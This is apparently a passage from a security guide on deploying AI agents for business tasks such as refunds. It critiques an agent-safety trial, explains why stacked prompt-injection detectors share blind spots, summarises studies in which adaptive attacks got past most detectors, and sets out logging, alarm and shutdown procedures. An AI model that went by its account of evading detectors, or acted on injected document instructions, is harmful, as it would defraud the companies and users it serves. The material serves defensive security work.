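Sohail and Haider ran each task once per setting, on their own system. Both unsafe actions occurred with the checks off, but if the checks made no difference, that would still happen by chance a quarter of the time. How the checks work is better evidence than this count, because software that stops when three clients are called John will prevent some mix-ups that the application's other checks can't detect.

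Sohail and Haider also claim more for the new layer than their trial supports. They write that it intercepted every violation before it reached the application, but their table of stops lists two as stopped by the application's workspace limits. They also write that the layer contained all failures independently, which the trial couldn't show because the application's own checks were never turned off.

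The researchers also did not switch off the layer's checks one at a time. They leave that experiment for future work, yet they list as confirmed the hypothesis that disabling each check increases the failure it was meant to prevent. It is also unclear whether the higher completion rate required the new layer, since clearer error messages from the application might have helped the model just as much. The multi-step jobs failed when the model sent all the actions in rapid succession, so a program that waited for each result might have fixed them without a person's approval.

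The paper reports that the agent was 13.5 times as fast as manual work, but the manual time of 81 seconds per action comes from industry figures. The perfect score for manual work appears to be an assumption, since people also confuse clients with similar names. None of the 25 tasks contained an injected instruction, so the trial provides useful evidence about ordinary mistakes but little evidence about attacks.

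### What zero failures shows

If a process fails at random with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The 25 tasks are therefore compatible with a true rate as high as one unsafe action in nine tasks. Six of them were ordinary work with nothing designed to elicit an unsafe action, and counting only the other 19 raises the upper bound to about 15%. Both figures assume that later requests resemble the tested ones, but an attacker will choose requests that don't.

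The bound suits behavior that depends on a model, such as whether it detects an ambiguous name. A refund limit in code, by contrast, gives the same result every time for the same input. Sohail and Haider compare their permission filter to a program's type checker, which would return the same answer on the hundredth run. They are right that repeating a test adds nothing, but passing three tests shows only that those three cases work.

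Such a rule needs other evidence. *Causality Laundering* (2026) lists the three classical requirements for a program that controls access: every request must pass through it, the agent must be unable to change it, and people must be able to verify its behaviour. The list of routes covers the first, attempts to alter the check from the agent's process cover the second, and tests at the limits help with the third.

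A mathematical proof can cover all inputs, but only for the part of the system it describes. Shivakumar and colleagues proved properties of Agenra's central decision functions. They still have to trust the code that carries calls to those functions, the developers' description of each tool, and any reviewer who approves an action. Agenra checks that an approval exists but can't check whether the reviewer was right.

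### Why failure rates don't multiply

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. Multiplying the rates suggests that together they miss only 1%, but the correct formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

If both detectors look for text that sounds like a command, a note written as a routine accounting remark can get past both. The second detector then misses almost everything the first one misses, so if the first misses 10%, the pair misses nearly 10%.

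In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got attacks past several detectors at once. Attacks in the public competition also carried over between models, which shows that different models can share a weakness. Asking a second model to review the first may therefore add less protection than expected. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, reports that attacks that beat the most resistant models in that competition were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

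To measure how much its checks overlap, a company can have every check in the test system record its decision on every call, even after another check has refused the call. It can then count the bad calls that only one check caught. A comparison with the account on file will usually add more than a second detector would, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker phrases the text.

### Attackers who adapt

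Many published results come from fixed attacks, which use the same texts against every defence, but a real attacker who fails can change the text and try again. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best existing attack on a model from October 2024 succeeded 11% of the time, while one that testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. In another test, with five attacker goals, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, because an average gives sending a harmless email the same weight as stealing a user's files.

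Nasr and colleagues ran the test of 12 defences that Willison described. Their automated attacks repeatedly try a text and use the result to improve it. Two defences that mark or repeat the user's request let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks, but more than 95% of adapted ones. In a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers between them succeeded in all of them.

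All 12 defences were designed to make the model resist attacks or to detect them. None limited what the agent's tools could do, so the study doesn't show that narrow adapters fail in the same way. *AutoDojo* tested both types of defence. Its attacking program had only six rounds to improve each text, and its only feedback was how often the text had succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from zero to 28.0%. CaMeL and another system that tracks the origin of values resisted the attacks much better, because rewording an instruction doesn't change where an account number came from.

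Adapted attacks got past PIGuard most often when the user's request was vague. The rate was 54.2% when the user asked the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list, and 17.3% when the user specified the action and its details. A test set of only precise requests will therefore make a general assistant look safer than it is.

Newer models resist most known attacks, but Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind found successful attacks on every model they tried. They searched for attacks using 16 cooperating agents, with up to 320 attempts per case. Attacks succeeded in 34 of 100 cases against the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, so the result measures only the model's own resistance.

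An attack program may find nothing because it is bad at attacking. *RAISED* (2026) describes one that never received a signal it could use to improve its texts, and doesn't count those runs as evidence of safety. A company should give human testers the complete rules and a few days to break them. For a refund adapter, they should spend less time on wording than on split payments, simultaneous calls, customers with similar names and ways to bypass the adapter.

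### What to log

Tests end, but the company's data, rules and models keep changing. The log therefore has to show what the agent tried to do as well as what it did. An entry for a refused refund could look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:42:07Z",
  "task": "t-58113",
  "user": "clerk-114",
  "agent": "accounts-assistant",
  "model": "model-version-7",
  "tool": "refund_invoice",
  "arguments": { "invoice_id": "2098", "amount": 31000 },
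  "documents_in_context": ["invoice-2098", "email-9917"],
  "decision": "refused",
  "check": "refund_limit",
  "rules_version": "41",
  "previous_entry_hash": "9c1e..."
}
```

The task number connects all the calls in one job, and the list of documents lets investigators find a poisoned email that several agents read. Sohail and Haider's system also records when it had to ask which client the user meant, when a user confirmed or cancelled a job, and how long the job waited. If a clerk approves most payments within a second, the confirmation step provides little protection.

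Knowing which version of the rules applied makes it possible to repeat an old decision exactly. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also use past requests to test new rules before they take effect. The software lists every request that the new rules would newly allow, refuse or send to a person. Someone should read the newly allowed requests first, because staff rarely report requests that were wrongly allowed.

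Each log entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash. The company should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that the log's administrators can't change.

### What refusals can reveal

A single refusal rarely shows whether a bad rule, a confused model or an attack caused it, so patterns of refusals across tasks and users are more useful.

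| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many users fail at the same ordinary task after a rule change | Bad rule | Compare decisions under the old and new rules |
| One tool rejects the same field again and again, whoever uses it | Faulty adapter or schema | Send a correct call by hand |
| Refusals rise across many tools after a model update | Confused model | Repeat the ordinary tasks with the old model |
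| An agent reads an outside document, then requests a tool the user didn't need | Attack | Read the document |
| Agents of several users propose the same unknown account | Attack | Find the document they all read |
| An agent tries invoice numbers in sequence | Attack or a badly planned search | Compare the calls with the user's request |
| Refusals suddenly drop to zero | The check has stopped running | Send a call that it must refuse |

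Model errors and faulty schemas are easy to confuse. Missing default values in Sohail and Haider's own contract caused five validation failures in a row, which could have looked like repeated mistakes by the model.

The last row needs an automatic test, because nobody complains when a check stops refusing requests. A script can request a forbidden test refund every hour and raise an alarm if the adapter doesn't reject it. The decoy documents can stay in place for a similar reason. No task needs them, so a search that returns one to a clerk points to a permission fault.

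The alarm for each rule should be based on how many calls that rule usually refuses. If a rule refuses 20 calls on a normal day and the refusals are independent, the daily count will rarely exceed about 33 (three standard deviations above the average) by chance. A single attempt to pay an unknown account should trigger an alarm even on a day with few refusals.

### Cutting off an agent

At Sohail and Haider's six seconds per action, a hijacked accounts assistant could book all 25 possible refunds of 300 euros in two and a half minutes. Few companies can respond to an alarm that quickly, so the daily limit of 1,000 euros has to contain the loss until someone does. The response should then follow a prepared order:

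1. Block the agent's identity at the adapters and in the finance system. Clerks can keep working by hand, because the agent has its own identity.
2. Cancel queued calls and open approval requests, including those of sub-agents.
3. Revoke the agent's tokens, along with any tokens it obtained by exchanging them. Replace the adapters' passwords and keys if the agent could have read them.
4. Save the logs and the agent's context before anyone restarts it.
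5. Remove the suspicious document from the index and from the agent's memory, or the restarted agent may read the same instructions again.
6. Use the task numbers to find every action since the agent first read the document, and reverse those that the company can still undo.

The block belongs outside the agent's own software. A stop button inside that software works only if the software responds to it, and *Stop Means Stop* notes that a fix inside each framework has to keep working through every new version. A check in front of the business systems can stay the same when the company changes frameworks.

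Blocking the agent too readily also causes problems, because anyone who can trigger the alarm with a strange invoice can stop the department's automated work. The company can first block refunds and email but leave searches on. If the agent may be leaking documents, the company has to stop searches as well.

The company should practise blocking the agent before an incident makes it necessary. In the test system, a script sends a harmless permitted call every second while an administrator follows the blocking procedure. The time between the decision to block the agent and the last successful call is the delay to expect in an incident. The exercise also shows whether the person on duty has the rights to block the agent.
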